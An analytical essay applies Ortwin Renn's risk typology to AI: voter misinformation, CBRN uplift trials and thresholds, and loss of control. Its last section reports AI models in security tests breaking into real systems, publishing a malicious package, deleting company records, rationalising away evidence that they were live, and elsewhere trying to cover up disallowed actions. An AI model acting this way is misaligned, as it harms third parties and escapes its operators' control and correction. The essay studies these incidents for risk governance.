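# Ortwin Renn's four types of risk applied to AI

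## Renn's four types of risk and the response to each

Ortwin Renn is a German sociologist of technology and the environment who studies how societies judge risks and decide what to do about them. He held a chair at the University of Stuttgart and directed the Potsdam institute now called the Research Institute for Sustainability (RIFS), where he is an affiliate scholar.

Renn and the political scientist Andreas Klinke developed a scheme that sorts risks by what makes them hard to handle. Simple risks can be dealt with by routine regulation. Complex risks call for measurement by experts, uncertain risks for precaution, and ambiguous risks for public deliberation. The standard statement of the scheme is Klinke and Renn's *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management*, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2002.

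The scheme goes back to a 1998 report on global environmental risks by the German Advisory Council on Global Change, a group of scientists who advise the federal government. The Council had to compare hazards as different as chemical plants, genetically modified crops and climate change. It defined a "normal area" of risks for which damage is limited, statistics are good, effects are reversible and there is little dispute. Other risks needed special measures to bring them back into the normal area, and some were so severe that the Council generally would not tolerate them. Klinke and Renn's simple risks are roughly those in the normal area.

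### Complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity

A simple risk is one whose causes, likelihood and harm are well understood and little disputed. Workplace accidents are close to this type. Germany had 4,893 fatal workplace accidents in 1960 and 381 in 2023, according to the lecture slides of Renn (2025), *Gefühlte Angst oder echte Bedrohung?* ("Felt fear or real threat?"), and fatal car accidents fell from 20,895 in 1972 to 2,893 in 2023. Regulation doesn't explain all of the decline, since medicine and the economy changed too, but the figures give an idea of how much routine measures can reduce a well-understood risk.

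Complexity is the difficulty of identifying and quantifying the causal links between a harm and its many possible causes. The causes may strengthen or cancel one another, feed back on themselves or take decades to show an effect, and people differ in how they react to the same dose. Working out these links is still possible, but it takes specialists, data and models.

Uncertainty is low confidence in the estimated chain of cause and effect, because knowledge is missing or because the effect is random. It has several components, and research affects them differently. Complexity often leads to uncertainty, but engineers may understand a very intricate machine well enough to estimate its failure rates reliably.

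Ambiguity means that several interpretations or value judgments of the same facts are legitimate. Schweizer and Juhola (2024), in *Navigating systemic risks*, give an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. When vaccines were scarce, most countries vaccinated the oldest people first, but the same evidence was compatible with starting with people who had weak immune systems, whatever their age.

Klinke and Renn insist on distinguishing uncertainty from ambiguity, and much of their scheme depends on the distinction. Uncertainty is a lack of clarity about facts, whereas people facing an ambiguous risk may agree on every fact and still disagree about how bad the outcome is or whether anyone should have to put up with it. Research can reduce uncertainty, except where it comes from chance itself, but cannot settle ambiguity, for which Klinke and Renn see discourse as the only remedy.

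Most risks combine complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity in different proportions. Smoking, particularly passive smoking, is now low in complexity and uncertainty but high in ambiguity, because people disagree about how far the state may restrict a habit. Nuclear energy is high in complexity and ambiguity, but decades of engineering analysis have left comparatively little uncertainty. Endocrine disruptors, which are chemicals that interfere with hormones, are high in complexity and uncertainty, because the causal links are many and confidence in them is low. The label "uncertain risk" therefore means a risk in which uncertainty is the main obstacle.

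In a later refinement, Schweizer, who has often written with Renn, and Juhola trace ambiguity to unresolved complexity and uncertainty, which lead to disagreements about the knowledge base and how to frame the problem. This is true of many disputes, but not of the one over smoking, which continues even though the science is about as settled as such science gets. The 2002 version, in which ambiguity can occur on its own, seems better.

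### The escalator

Klinke and Renn drew a diagram, which they called the risk management escalator, to show how the response changes with the type of risk. As a risk moves from simple to complex, then uncertain, then ambiguous, more groups join those already taking part, and the kind of conflict they have to work through changes.

A simple risk, the lowest level, involves no serious conflict, so the responsible agency's staff can handle it alone. They discuss it internally, look at the statistics, apply the existing rules and check that firms comply.

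When the risk is complex, the agency brings in outside experts. The conflict is cognitive, meaning that it is about facts. Toxicologists, for example, may disagree about which of several substances causes an illness, or at what dose. The appropriate response is a cognitive discourse, which aims for the best available description of the risk. The agency can hold expert hearings or use the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates, see the others' estimates and reasons, and then revise their own. Lay participation adds little because evidence can settle the dispute.

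When a risk is uncertain, the discussion should include stakeholders, above all industry and the groups directly affected. Experts can describe what they do not know, but they have no special authority to decide how much caution is warranted. Regulators who are too strict deprive society of benefits to avoid a danger that may not exist, while those who are too lax may let people suffer harm that a little caution would have prevented. The conflict is therefore evaluative as well as cognitive. Klinke and Renn recommend a reflective discourse, typically a round table or mediation, in which the people who would bear the consequences of either error weigh the two against each other.

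When a risk is ambiguous, the general public joins the discussion too. The conflict is now also normative, because people differ over values, fairness, and the kind of society they want the technology to serve. In a participatory discourse, citizens' juries or consensus conferences use expert evidence to work through these differences. Klinke and Renn add that regulators must open the evaluation itself to the public, rather than just listen to public concerns and then evaluate the risk themselves. Agencies tend to overlook this condition.

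Renn still uses the ladder. In his 2025 lecture, he pairs expert hearings and group Delphis with the analysis of a risk, round tables and mediation with organised interests, and citizens' assemblies with individuals outside any organised group.

Matching the response to the type of risk, as the diagram does, also avoids waste. Public deliberation takes time and money, and a citizens' jury on the breaking strength of a crane cable would waste both. Agencies probably make the opposite mistake more often, answering a dispute about values with another expert report that convinces nobody who wasn't already convinced.

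Klinke and Renn proposed that a screening panel decide which type each new risk belongs to before the assessment begins. In a 2005 white paper for the International Risk Governance Council, a foundation that advises on risk policy, Renn described such a panel as made up of risk assessors, risk managers and key stakeholders such as industry and non-governmental organisations. The panel's composition matters because calling a risk merely complex in effect decides that only experts need to take part. A manufacturer will often have reason to prefer that label and its opponents will have reason to resist it, so the choice of type is open to dispute.

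### The three strategies

The escalator determines who talks to whom. Klinke and Renn distinguish three strategies for how the participants then handle the risk, one for each difficulty.

The risk-based strategy is the answer to complexity. Experts estimate the probability of a harm and its extent, and regulators set priorities by combining the two numbers. In the plainest version they multiply them:

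expected damage = probability × extent of damage

On this measure, an accident with a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100 people counts the same as one that kills a single person every ten years on average, because both come to 0.1 expected deaths a year. A regulator who fears large accidents more than small ones can give the extent of damage more weight than its probability. Regulators can then use standards, thresholds and cost-effectiveness tests, which show where a given sum of money prevents the most harm.

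All of this requires reliable numbers. Klinke and Renn consider the risk-based strategy counterproductive when the numbers are largely guesswork, because a ranking computed from unreliable inputs gives a false impression of precision.

The precaution-based strategy applies at that point and aims to make surprises survivable. Regulators contain the risk in space and time, monitor it, look for substitutes and prefer reversible steps. They may also require firms to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable or to use the best available control technology. Klinke and Renn wanted a version of precaution that is consistent with scientific risk assessment, treats similar cases alike and names specific measures.

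They also saw a difficulty that advocates of precaution often overlook. Nearly everything new is somewhat uncertain, so a regulator can't use uncertainty alone to decide where to begin. They propose looking for other signs of danger. Even if nobody can estimate the damage, people may still know whether a substance would spread around the globe, last for centuries and be hard to remove. They use these properties as a substitute for severity when the probability and extent of damage are unknown.

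The discourse-based strategy responds to ambiguity through structured deliberation about values with affected people and the public. It can include legal proceedings, mediation and the citizen participation formats at the top of the escalator. Klinke and Renn do not intend deliberation to replace analysis. They want both a fair process and a sensible decision, and do not accept one as an excuse for lacking the other.

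### Nine criteria and six classes

Klinke and Renn choose a strategy for a hazard by assessing it against nine criteria. Two are the classical ones, extent of damage and probability of occurrence, and a third, incertitude, is how reliable the estimates of those two are. Ubiquity is the geographical spread of the damage, persistency is its duration, and reversibility is the chance of restoring the earlier state. The delay effect is the time between the triggering event and the harm. Violation of equity is whether some people enjoy the benefits while others bear the risk. Potential of mobilisation is the likelihood that a risk will offend people's interests or values enough to cause conflict and protest.

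The nine criteria can combine in many ways. Klinke and Renn single out six classes of serious risk, which they name after figures from Greek antiquity, and assign two classes to each of the three strategies.

| Class | Profile | Example | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Very large damage, very low probability, both fairly well known | Nuclear power plants | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Large and known damage, probability unknown | Earthquakes | Risk-based |
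| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Release of genetically modified plants | Precaution-based |
| Pandora | Widespread, persistent and irreversible effects, with thin evidence of harm | Persistent organic pollutants | Precaution-based |
| Cassandra | High probability and large damage, but a long delay | Human-made climate change | Discourse-based |
| Medusa | Low probability and small damage in expert eyes, strong public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Discourse-based |

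The names are easier to remember than the profiles. A Cyclops has one eye, so it sees only one side of the risk. The Pythia, the oracle at Delphi, gave answers nobody could interpret with confidence. Cassandra gave true warnings that people ignored.

A decision tree of five questions sorts each risk into a class. The questions are whether the damage could be catastrophic, whether experts know the probability, whether the effects would be widespread, lasting and irreversible, whether they would appear only after a long delay, and whether the risk provokes a stronger public reaction than its measured size would suggest. For instance, a large dam could cause a catastrophe, and engineers can estimate how often dams fail, so it belongs to the sword of Damocles class.

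The strategies within each pair differ. Damocles risks call for reducing the possible disaster and preparing for emergencies. Cyclops risks call for finding the missing probability, although it is unclear how a strategy that needs probabilities can be the main one where none exist. Pythia risks call for containment and research, and Pandora risks call for substitutes. For Cassandra risks, the public needs to take a distant danger more seriously. For Medusa risks, the aim is to build confidence, which assumes that the experts have judged the danger correctly.

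The classes and the types do not match perfectly. Klinke and Renn consider nuclear energy highly ambiguous, yet they class it as a Damocles risk, which calls for the risk-based strategy. One can defend this by treating the class as a guide to the first response and the escalator as a guide to who else must take part. But a reader who uses only the table of classes may reach a narrower answer than one who starts from the three difficulties.

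### Systemic risk

In 2011 Renn, Klinke and van Asselt applied the three difficulties to "risk governance" in *Coping with Complexity, Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Risk Governance*. The term covers all the actors and processes behind binding decisions about risk, not just the agency in charge. Since then Renn has concentrated on systemic risks, which are high in complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity and have effects that spread beyond the area where they began.

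Renn explains in *The Systemic Risk Perspective* that conventional risks stay within limits of space and time and follow fairly linear chains of cause and effect, so a well-aimed intervention can break the chain. Systemic risks, by contrast, cross borders and sectors. Their causes and effects are linked partly by chance, and they have tipping points, where a small additional push produces a large and often irreversible change. Schweizer and Juhola add that policy tends to lag behind such risks, partly because of how societies perceive them.

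Much ordinary regulation works by trial and error, with an agency setting a limit, watching the results and adjusting. In his 2025 lecture, Renn warns against this approach where a tipping point lies ahead, because an error may be impossible to correct.

The original scheme classifies each risk separately by its dominant difficulty. A systemic risk has no single dominant difficulty, so it goes to the top of the escalator and needs measurement, precaution and deliberation together. Analysts also need to study the links between systems. Renn wants scientists to make "the interactions themselves the primary focus" of their models, according to *Polycrisis and Systemic Risks* (2025), a RIFS notice on his review with Huan Liu of Kyoto University. Liu and Renn recommend stress tests that simulate several crises at once. They reserve the term "polycrisis" for crises that have already broken out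 and reinforce one another, whereas a systemic risk has not yet materialised.

Renn considers the extension unfinished. In an interview with the BfR, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, he said that effective regulation is bringing conventional risks such as unsafe food under control, but the right instruments for systemic risks are still missing. In *New Challenges for Risk Governance* (2025), he again finds the traditional approach insufficient and proposes a framework built around systemic risk. Combining all three strategies is a sound principle, but it gives regulators less guidance than the older scheme, whose main attraction was that it indicated which strategy to try first.

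### What Renn has written on AI

Klinke and Renn did not discuss AI in 2002. Renn's main text on the subject is Schweizer and Renn's *Die Identifizierung von Emerging Risks durch KI* ("Identifying emerging risks with AI", 2021), a short chapter that deals with AI chiefly as a tool for finding risks. It appeared in *Verantwortungsvoller Einsatz von KI?* by Ammon, Dössel and colleagues, the concluding volume of a working group on responsibility and AI at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences.

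Emerging risks are new or future threats about which little or nothing is known, including new combinations of familiar risks. Schweizer and Renn distinguish three kinds: dangers that people have noticed but do not yet understand (their example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9), dangers that nobody has thought of, and dangers that were known but underestimated, like the pandemic. In Renn's terms, uncertainty dominates all three. Such risks first appear as scattered weak signals, and the hope is that AI could find these in large amounts of data in time.

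Schweizer and Renn see several obstacles to using machine learning to detect emerging risks. Machine learning needs many examples, and by definition there are few for emerging risks. Nobody can specify exactly what the system should look for. The patterns it finds may be due to chance, and more data do not automatically bring more information. People must therefore provide the framework and the criteria for separating signal from noise. They must also provide what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, the creative step of inventing a hypothesis that would explain a surprising observation. Schweizer and Renn wrote that abduction succeeds "so far" only through human intelligence.

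The caveat was warranted, because that claim no longer holds. AI systems now produce original results in mathematics and the natural sciences, which they could not do without forming hypotheses of their own. The chapter's 2021 description of AI as a statistical pattern finder that depends on learning rules supplied in advance is also outdated. Current systems check and revise their own work, though imperfectly, so they no longer fit the chapter's contrast with humans, who know they are fallible and can question their conclusions. Data on unprecedented events are still scarce, and there is still a danger of mistaking coincidence for a warning.

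Schweizer and Renn conclude that the moral evaluation of the options for managing a risk must remain with humans, and that opportunities and risks should be weighed in deliberation with stakeholders and the public. These demands restate the upper steps of the escalator. Neither depends on what AI is unable to do, so progress in AI does not refute them.

The same volume contains the closest thing to a statement by Renn on harms from AI. In its opening recommendations, which the members of the working group endorsed jointly, Ammon and colleagues warn that people may accept the outputs of automated systems without reflection, so that errors or unjustified discrimination go unnoticed. They hold that no general principle can automatically settle the ethical problems of such systems, and that people have to decide case by case according to accepted values. They also want legislators to regulate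 systems whose results people cannot follow, sector by sector. This is close to the response to ambiguous risk, but the recommendations do not use Renn's categories.

His other writing on digital technology is broader or briefer. IASS's *The Opportunities and Risks of Digitalisation for Sustainable Development* (2021) summarises a 2021 study in which Renn, Grischa Beier and Schweizer called for a precautionary and participatory approach to digitalisation. They worry about path dependencies, meaning early choices that are hard to reverse unless somebody spots them in time. Renn's *KI und Arbeitsschutz* (2023), a one-page piece in the journal *Technische Sicherheit*, covers AI and workplace safety, and its subtitle describes it as a sober balance of opportunities and risks. His work on systemic risk includes cybersecurity as an example. The overview of systemic risks in his 2025 lecture ranges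 from climate change and biodiversity loss to corruption, political polarisation and threats to cultural identity, but does not include AI.

Renn appears never to have assigned AI harms to the four types, so the sections that follow apply his scheme to them. They test measurement on catastrophic misuse, where people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm; precaution on loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them; and public deliberation on bias. Renn might well sort these harms differently.

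## The case for measurement: product errors and catastrophic misuse

Supporters of measurement want to apply the risk-based strategy to AI, much as regulators do with drugs or food additives. This is easy to defend for everyday product errors but harder for catastrophic misuse, because the worst cases have not happened and nobody can count them.

### A simple risk: wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit commissioned a test of seven AI chatbots and search tools on common voter questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The testers collected more than 150,000 answers on 63 close races. Innovating for the Public Good (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate.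 In 5.9% of answers, the error could lead someone to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT in one in ten.

A chatbot giving voters the wrong registration deadline is close to a simple risk in Renn's sense. Anyone can look up the correct date, the harm is plain, and nobody defends giving voters the wrong one. The remedy is also routine. A regulator could set a maximum error rate, repeat the test before each election, and require any chatbot that exceeds the limit to send voters to the official election website instead.

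The companies' replies fit the same pattern. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic objected that part of the test ran through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the developer and web versions and found similar results. This disagreement is about facts, and further testing can settle it.

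Counting errors works less well when people can dispute what counts as an error. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes another test, in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The higher figure depends on what the testers considered biased or a poor source. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots have also recommended candidates to voters. Nobody can calculate an error rate for these recommendations because there is no official correct choice.

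### Why catastrophic misuse is a Cyclops risk

Klinke and Renn's decision tree quickly classifies catastrophic misuse as a Cyclops risk. The damage could be catastrophic, and experts can roughly estimate its size from past epidemics and wars, but nobody knows the probability. The 2002 paper put nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in the same class.

The probability is hard to estimate because it depends on people's choices. Earthquakes do not respond to building codes, but attackers look for whatever the defenders have overlooked. There are also too few past attacks to extrapolate from. Experts can still split the problem into parts:

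expected successful attacks a year = attempts a year × chance that an attempt succeeds

AI could raise either part. It might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried, and it might help those who do try. Researchers can study the second effect in experiments, and since 2025 they have done so on a fairly large scale.

### What the trials found

The trials measure "uplift", or how much more people can do with AI than without it. In the usual design, one group of novices has AI models and the internet, a second group has only the internet, and assessors compare their results.

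The uplift is large on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Their headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so it is somewhat larger than the roughly 3.5-fold rise in accuracy. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four task sets that the experts had attempted. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

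The study has weaknesses. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed rather than random order, and everyone knew which condition they were in. On one set of virology problems, AI made no clear difference, perhaps because the participants had already received the key scientific paper. The study also covered only work done on a computer.

Most of the advantage disappeared in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, run in the summer of 2025. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet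 (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The models ran without their safety filters, so safeguards do not explain the result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The group with AI did get further before failing. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more of its members succeeded. The researchers later added an analysis of all the tasks together, which estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI slightly hindering novices to AI more than doubling their chances.

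The main result is also not strong evidence that AI does not help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would first have to set up. The models tested are now well out of date, and OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, cites evidence that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

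Even so, the trial shows why measurement is worthwhile. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual rate was about half the predicted rate in the internet group and about a fifth of it in the AI group. Without the trial, regulators might have relied on a forecast that AI more than doubles a novice's chances.

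### From a trial to a threshold

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) came closer to what a regulator would need. The team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training to write plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, some with an unreleased AI model and some with only internet search. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

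The team had decided in advance that the model would count as giving "material uplift" only if it improved at least one measure of plan quality by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale. The improvement had to appear both when people planned with AI from the start and when they used it to revise an earlier plan.

Only the radiological plans crossed that threshold, and the model helped least with biological ones. Amazon then trained the model to correct the problem, updated its content filters and repeated the test, and the model fell below the threshold. This is an example of the risk-based strategy of setting a limit, measuring, fixing the fault and measuring again. Because Amazon had separate results for each kind of weapon, it could also see where to concentrate its effort.

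The evidence has two limits. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores are expert judgements about what would happen. Amazon's staff tested their own company's model against thresholds they had helped to write, and a regulator would want an outside body to run the tests, write the thresholds, or both.

The choice of comparison also matters. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection compared an early version of its Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing rival. This isolates the danger a new release adds. But if every developer compares its model with the latest rival, each increase can look small while the total danger keeps growing. Reflection's trial also stopped at written plans and was too small to give statistically significant results.

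The risk of cyberattacks is easier to measure than the risk of biological attacks because cyberattacks happen often enough for analysts to estimate probabilities from recorded incidents. But analysts can rarely tell from a count of breaches which attackers used AI or whether they would have succeeded without it. This attribution problem is an example of complexity in Renn's sense, and investigators can reduce it with better data.

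### Probability times damage

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the missing probability. Suppose an attack would kill one million people, and its annual probability without AI is between one in a million and one in 1,000. The expected toll is then between 1 and 1,000 deaths a year. Suppose also that AI raises the probability by 40%, and that a safeguard costing $100 million a year would remove the whole increase.

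| Annual probability without AI | Expected deaths a year without AI | Deaths a year added by AI | Safeguard's cost per death prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.4 | $250 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 4 | $25 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 40 | $2.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 | $250,000 |

The safeguard is easy to justify in the last row but hard to justify in the first. Klinke and Renn had this kind of case in mind when they warned against ranking risks by numbers that are largely guesswork.

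The example also contains the best answer to that warning. If society will pay up to $10 million to prevent a death, the safeguard is worthwhile whenever the annual probability is above one in 40,000. The regulator therefore needs only some confidence about whether the probability is above or below that threshold, not its exact value. Rough evidence can be enough if the true probability isn't close to the threshold. At present, though, experts could reasonably disagree even about whether it is above or below.

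### How the EU and companies sort AI risks

The EU's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but its tiers depend mainly on what a system is used for. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, including hiring and the safe operation of power grids. Some other systems, such as chatbots, must meet disclosure requirements, and most systems face no special rules.

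Renn sorts risks by how much people know and agree about them. A hiring tool and a safety component for a power grid can both be high-risk under the EU AI Act. Renn's scheme could place them in different types, because people mainly dispute whether the hiring tool is fair, while engineers can measure how often the grid component fails. His types indicate what kind of regulation a system needs, in addition to the amount indicated by its tier under the Act.

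Like the Act, company thresholds start from severity. Amazon's test considered only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, to obtain and smuggle nuclear material. According to Gupta and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also tie model releases to risk thresholds, but the companies define and test the thresholds differently, so their results are hard to compare.

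Since August 2025, the Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk", a term that means something different in the Act than in Renn's work. Under the legal definition, which Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) analyse in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale to the products built on a model. Regulators presume that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

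A code of practice from July 2025 explains how providers can comply. It specifies four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Older models can also give some help with weapons, so it isn't obvious how a risk can be "specific" to the newest ones. Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk counts as specific under the law only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. Uplift trials can measure that difference if they compare new models with old ones. Hacker and colleagues criticise an odd consequence of this reading, which is that a danger equally great in old and new models does not count as systemic, however great it is.

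Renn's concept, by contrast, depends largely on how far harm spreads. A small model that many banks had built into their systems could be systemic in this sense and still fall outside the Act's definition. Hacker and colleagues would keep a size threshold as a practical way to decide which companies to regulate, but would not use it to define the risk. That seems right, since computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to where a model is used.

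### Can a strategy work without its main number?

The most direct objection to measuring misuse is that the risk-based strategy for the Cyclops class needs a probability, and that number is missing. But Klinke and Renn's 2002 paper combines this strategy with precaution, research to find the probability, liability for damage, and insurance. Liability gives a developer a financial reason to look for dangers before anyone else finds them. Insurance puts a price on those dangers. An insurer that charges $1 million a year to cover $1 billion of damage and expects to make a profit must believe that the annual probability of a full payout is below one in 1,000.

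Both tools are weakest for the largest disasters. At $10 million per death, the million deaths in the example above would come to $10 trillion, more than any developer or insurer could pay. A company that would go bankrupt long before paying in full has little financial reason to care about damage beyond what it could pay, and an insurer would base its premium only on the damage it had agreed to cover.

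Trials can estimate how much AI helps a person who tries to build a weapon, but not how many people will try. Governments depend on police and intelligence work to estimate that number, and the results are much rougher.

Thresholds also require a rule for inconclusive trials. Under Amazon's rule, a model fails only if the trial shows a statistically significant improvement, so it passes if the evidence is too weak to show one. This may be acceptable with 527 participants, but a developer could pass almost any model by testing it on a handful of people. A regulator could require a minimum sample size, or make the developer show that any uplift is below the limit. The second option puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is already a step towards precaution.

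Klinke and Renn's reply therefore justifies using measurement to guide decisions about misuse, provided that other tools cover what it misses. It does not show that thresholds are enough.

### Harms that emerge from interaction

Complexity theorists raise the deeper objection that the worst failures of connected systems come from the connections, so experts who test each part separately will miss them. Hacker and colleagues apply this to AI. Several models may fail at once because their developers trained them on similar data, or a platform may amplify a model's errors and feed them back to it.

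This is a fair criticism of most current tests. Researchers cannot learn from a trial with one model and one novice what happens when thousands of AI agents interact, or when a cyberattack hits several services that depend on the same model. It is a less persuasive argument against measurement in general. Zhang and colleagues let participants combine several models, so trials can include at least some interactions. Systemic risk is best understood in finance, where supervisors use quantitative indicators of how a failure could spread from one institution to others.

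Renn answers that complexity becomes uncertainty when experts fail to resolve it. On this view, the theorists' argument is a reason to move some AI risks up a step, from measurement to precaution, rather than a refutation of his scheme. It is hard to know when to do this, because experts may wrongly believe that they understand a system.

One way to test forecasters is to check whether their predictions come true. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, forecasters overestimated the AI group's success about fivefold, even though the experiment involved only five tasks in a single laboratory. Forecasts of how thousands of AI systems will affect one another deserve less trust until they have a better record.

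## The case for precaution: loss of control

Nobody can estimate the probability of loss of control well enough to rank it against other dangers, and this is the best argument for precaution.

Suppose a severe loss of control would kill 100 million people, and one expert puts the chance of it over the next ten years at 0.1% while another puts it at 20%. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year on the first estimate and 2 million on the second. A regulator comparing this with a disease that reliably kills 100,000 people a year would consider the disease ten times worse if it relied on the first expert, and loss of control twenty times worse if it relied on the second.

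Better tests may not close the gap. For catastrophic misuse, a Cyclops risk, researchers can at least measure how much AI helps a novice. For loss of control, they have to test the AI system's own behaviour, which, unlike a chemical's toxicity, may change when the system treats the situation as a test. AI systems also change every few months, so a good record for one model is weak evidence about the next. And if a severe loss of control were irreversible, regulators could not learn by trial and error.

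### Four components of uncertainty

Klinke and Renn divide uncertainty into four components, which *The precautionary principle* (Renn, Stirling and Müller-Herold, 2004) also uses. Variability means that individuals respond differently to the same stimulus. Measurement error includes errors from imprecise instruments, faulty models and extrapolation, for example from animals to humans or from large doses to small ones. Indeterminacy is a genuinely random relationship between cause and effect. Lack of knowledge covers everything that nobody has studied.

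Research can describe variability and estimate the probability of random effects, but it doesn't remove either. Better methods reduce measurement error. Research also reduces lack of knowledge, but researchers can't tell how much remains.

Genetically modified crops show why it helps to separate the components. Biologists can measure how far pollen travels and how much the distance varies with the weather. They can estimate how much the results of a small field trial would differ from those on whole farms, and they can treat a cross between a crop and a wild relative as a chance event with a rough frequency. They can't determine from any of this whether a transferred gene might change an ecosystem in thirty years in a way nobody has looked for. A scientist who calls the crops well tested and one who calls them a gamble may agree on every measurement but disagree about how much is still unknown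 and how much weight it deserves. More field trials of the same kind won't resolve that disagreement.

### The incidents of 2026

The most direct evidence on loss of control comes from four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed three of them on July 30, 2026, and a fourth later. In the tests, which the outside firm Irregular had built, a model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's computer. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

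In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task.

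*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) found two faults in the models' behaviour: biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and recklessness, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but clearer evidence that it was not barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, and it now thinks it relied too much on what the models said they believed.

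The company found no sign that the models had coordinated with other AI agents, pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done. It did not find a single root cause either. Its tests before release had not shown misalignment this severe. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

These incidents meet only half of the definition of loss of control. The models acted against their operators' intentions, but there is little evidence that nobody could have stopped them. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as planned. The delay in noticing is more worrying, because operators cannot correct behaviour they do not know about. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and the company found the fourth incident, from January, only in August.

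The finding that the models concealed nothing applies only to these four cases. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, lists attempts to cover up disallowed actions among the notable unwanted behaviours of Claude and other AI systems. The assessment also does not cover a separate incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

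All this evidence comes from hacking exercises in which the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so it cannot be used to estimate a rate for ordinary use.

### What the experts disagree about

Experts disagree widely about loss of control. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the academic literature on existential risk from AI and describe a polarised debate. Prominent scientists signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while critics call the idea of AI beyond human control scientifically unfounded. An expert who sums up the risk as a single percentage merges the four components, so it helps to take them one at a time.

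Variability between models is large, so a statement about "AI systems" in general hides important differences. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%.

A single model's behaviour can be indeterminate. The internal research model stopped its attack once it identified its target as real. But when the company restarted it from earlier points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the good outcome may have been luck.

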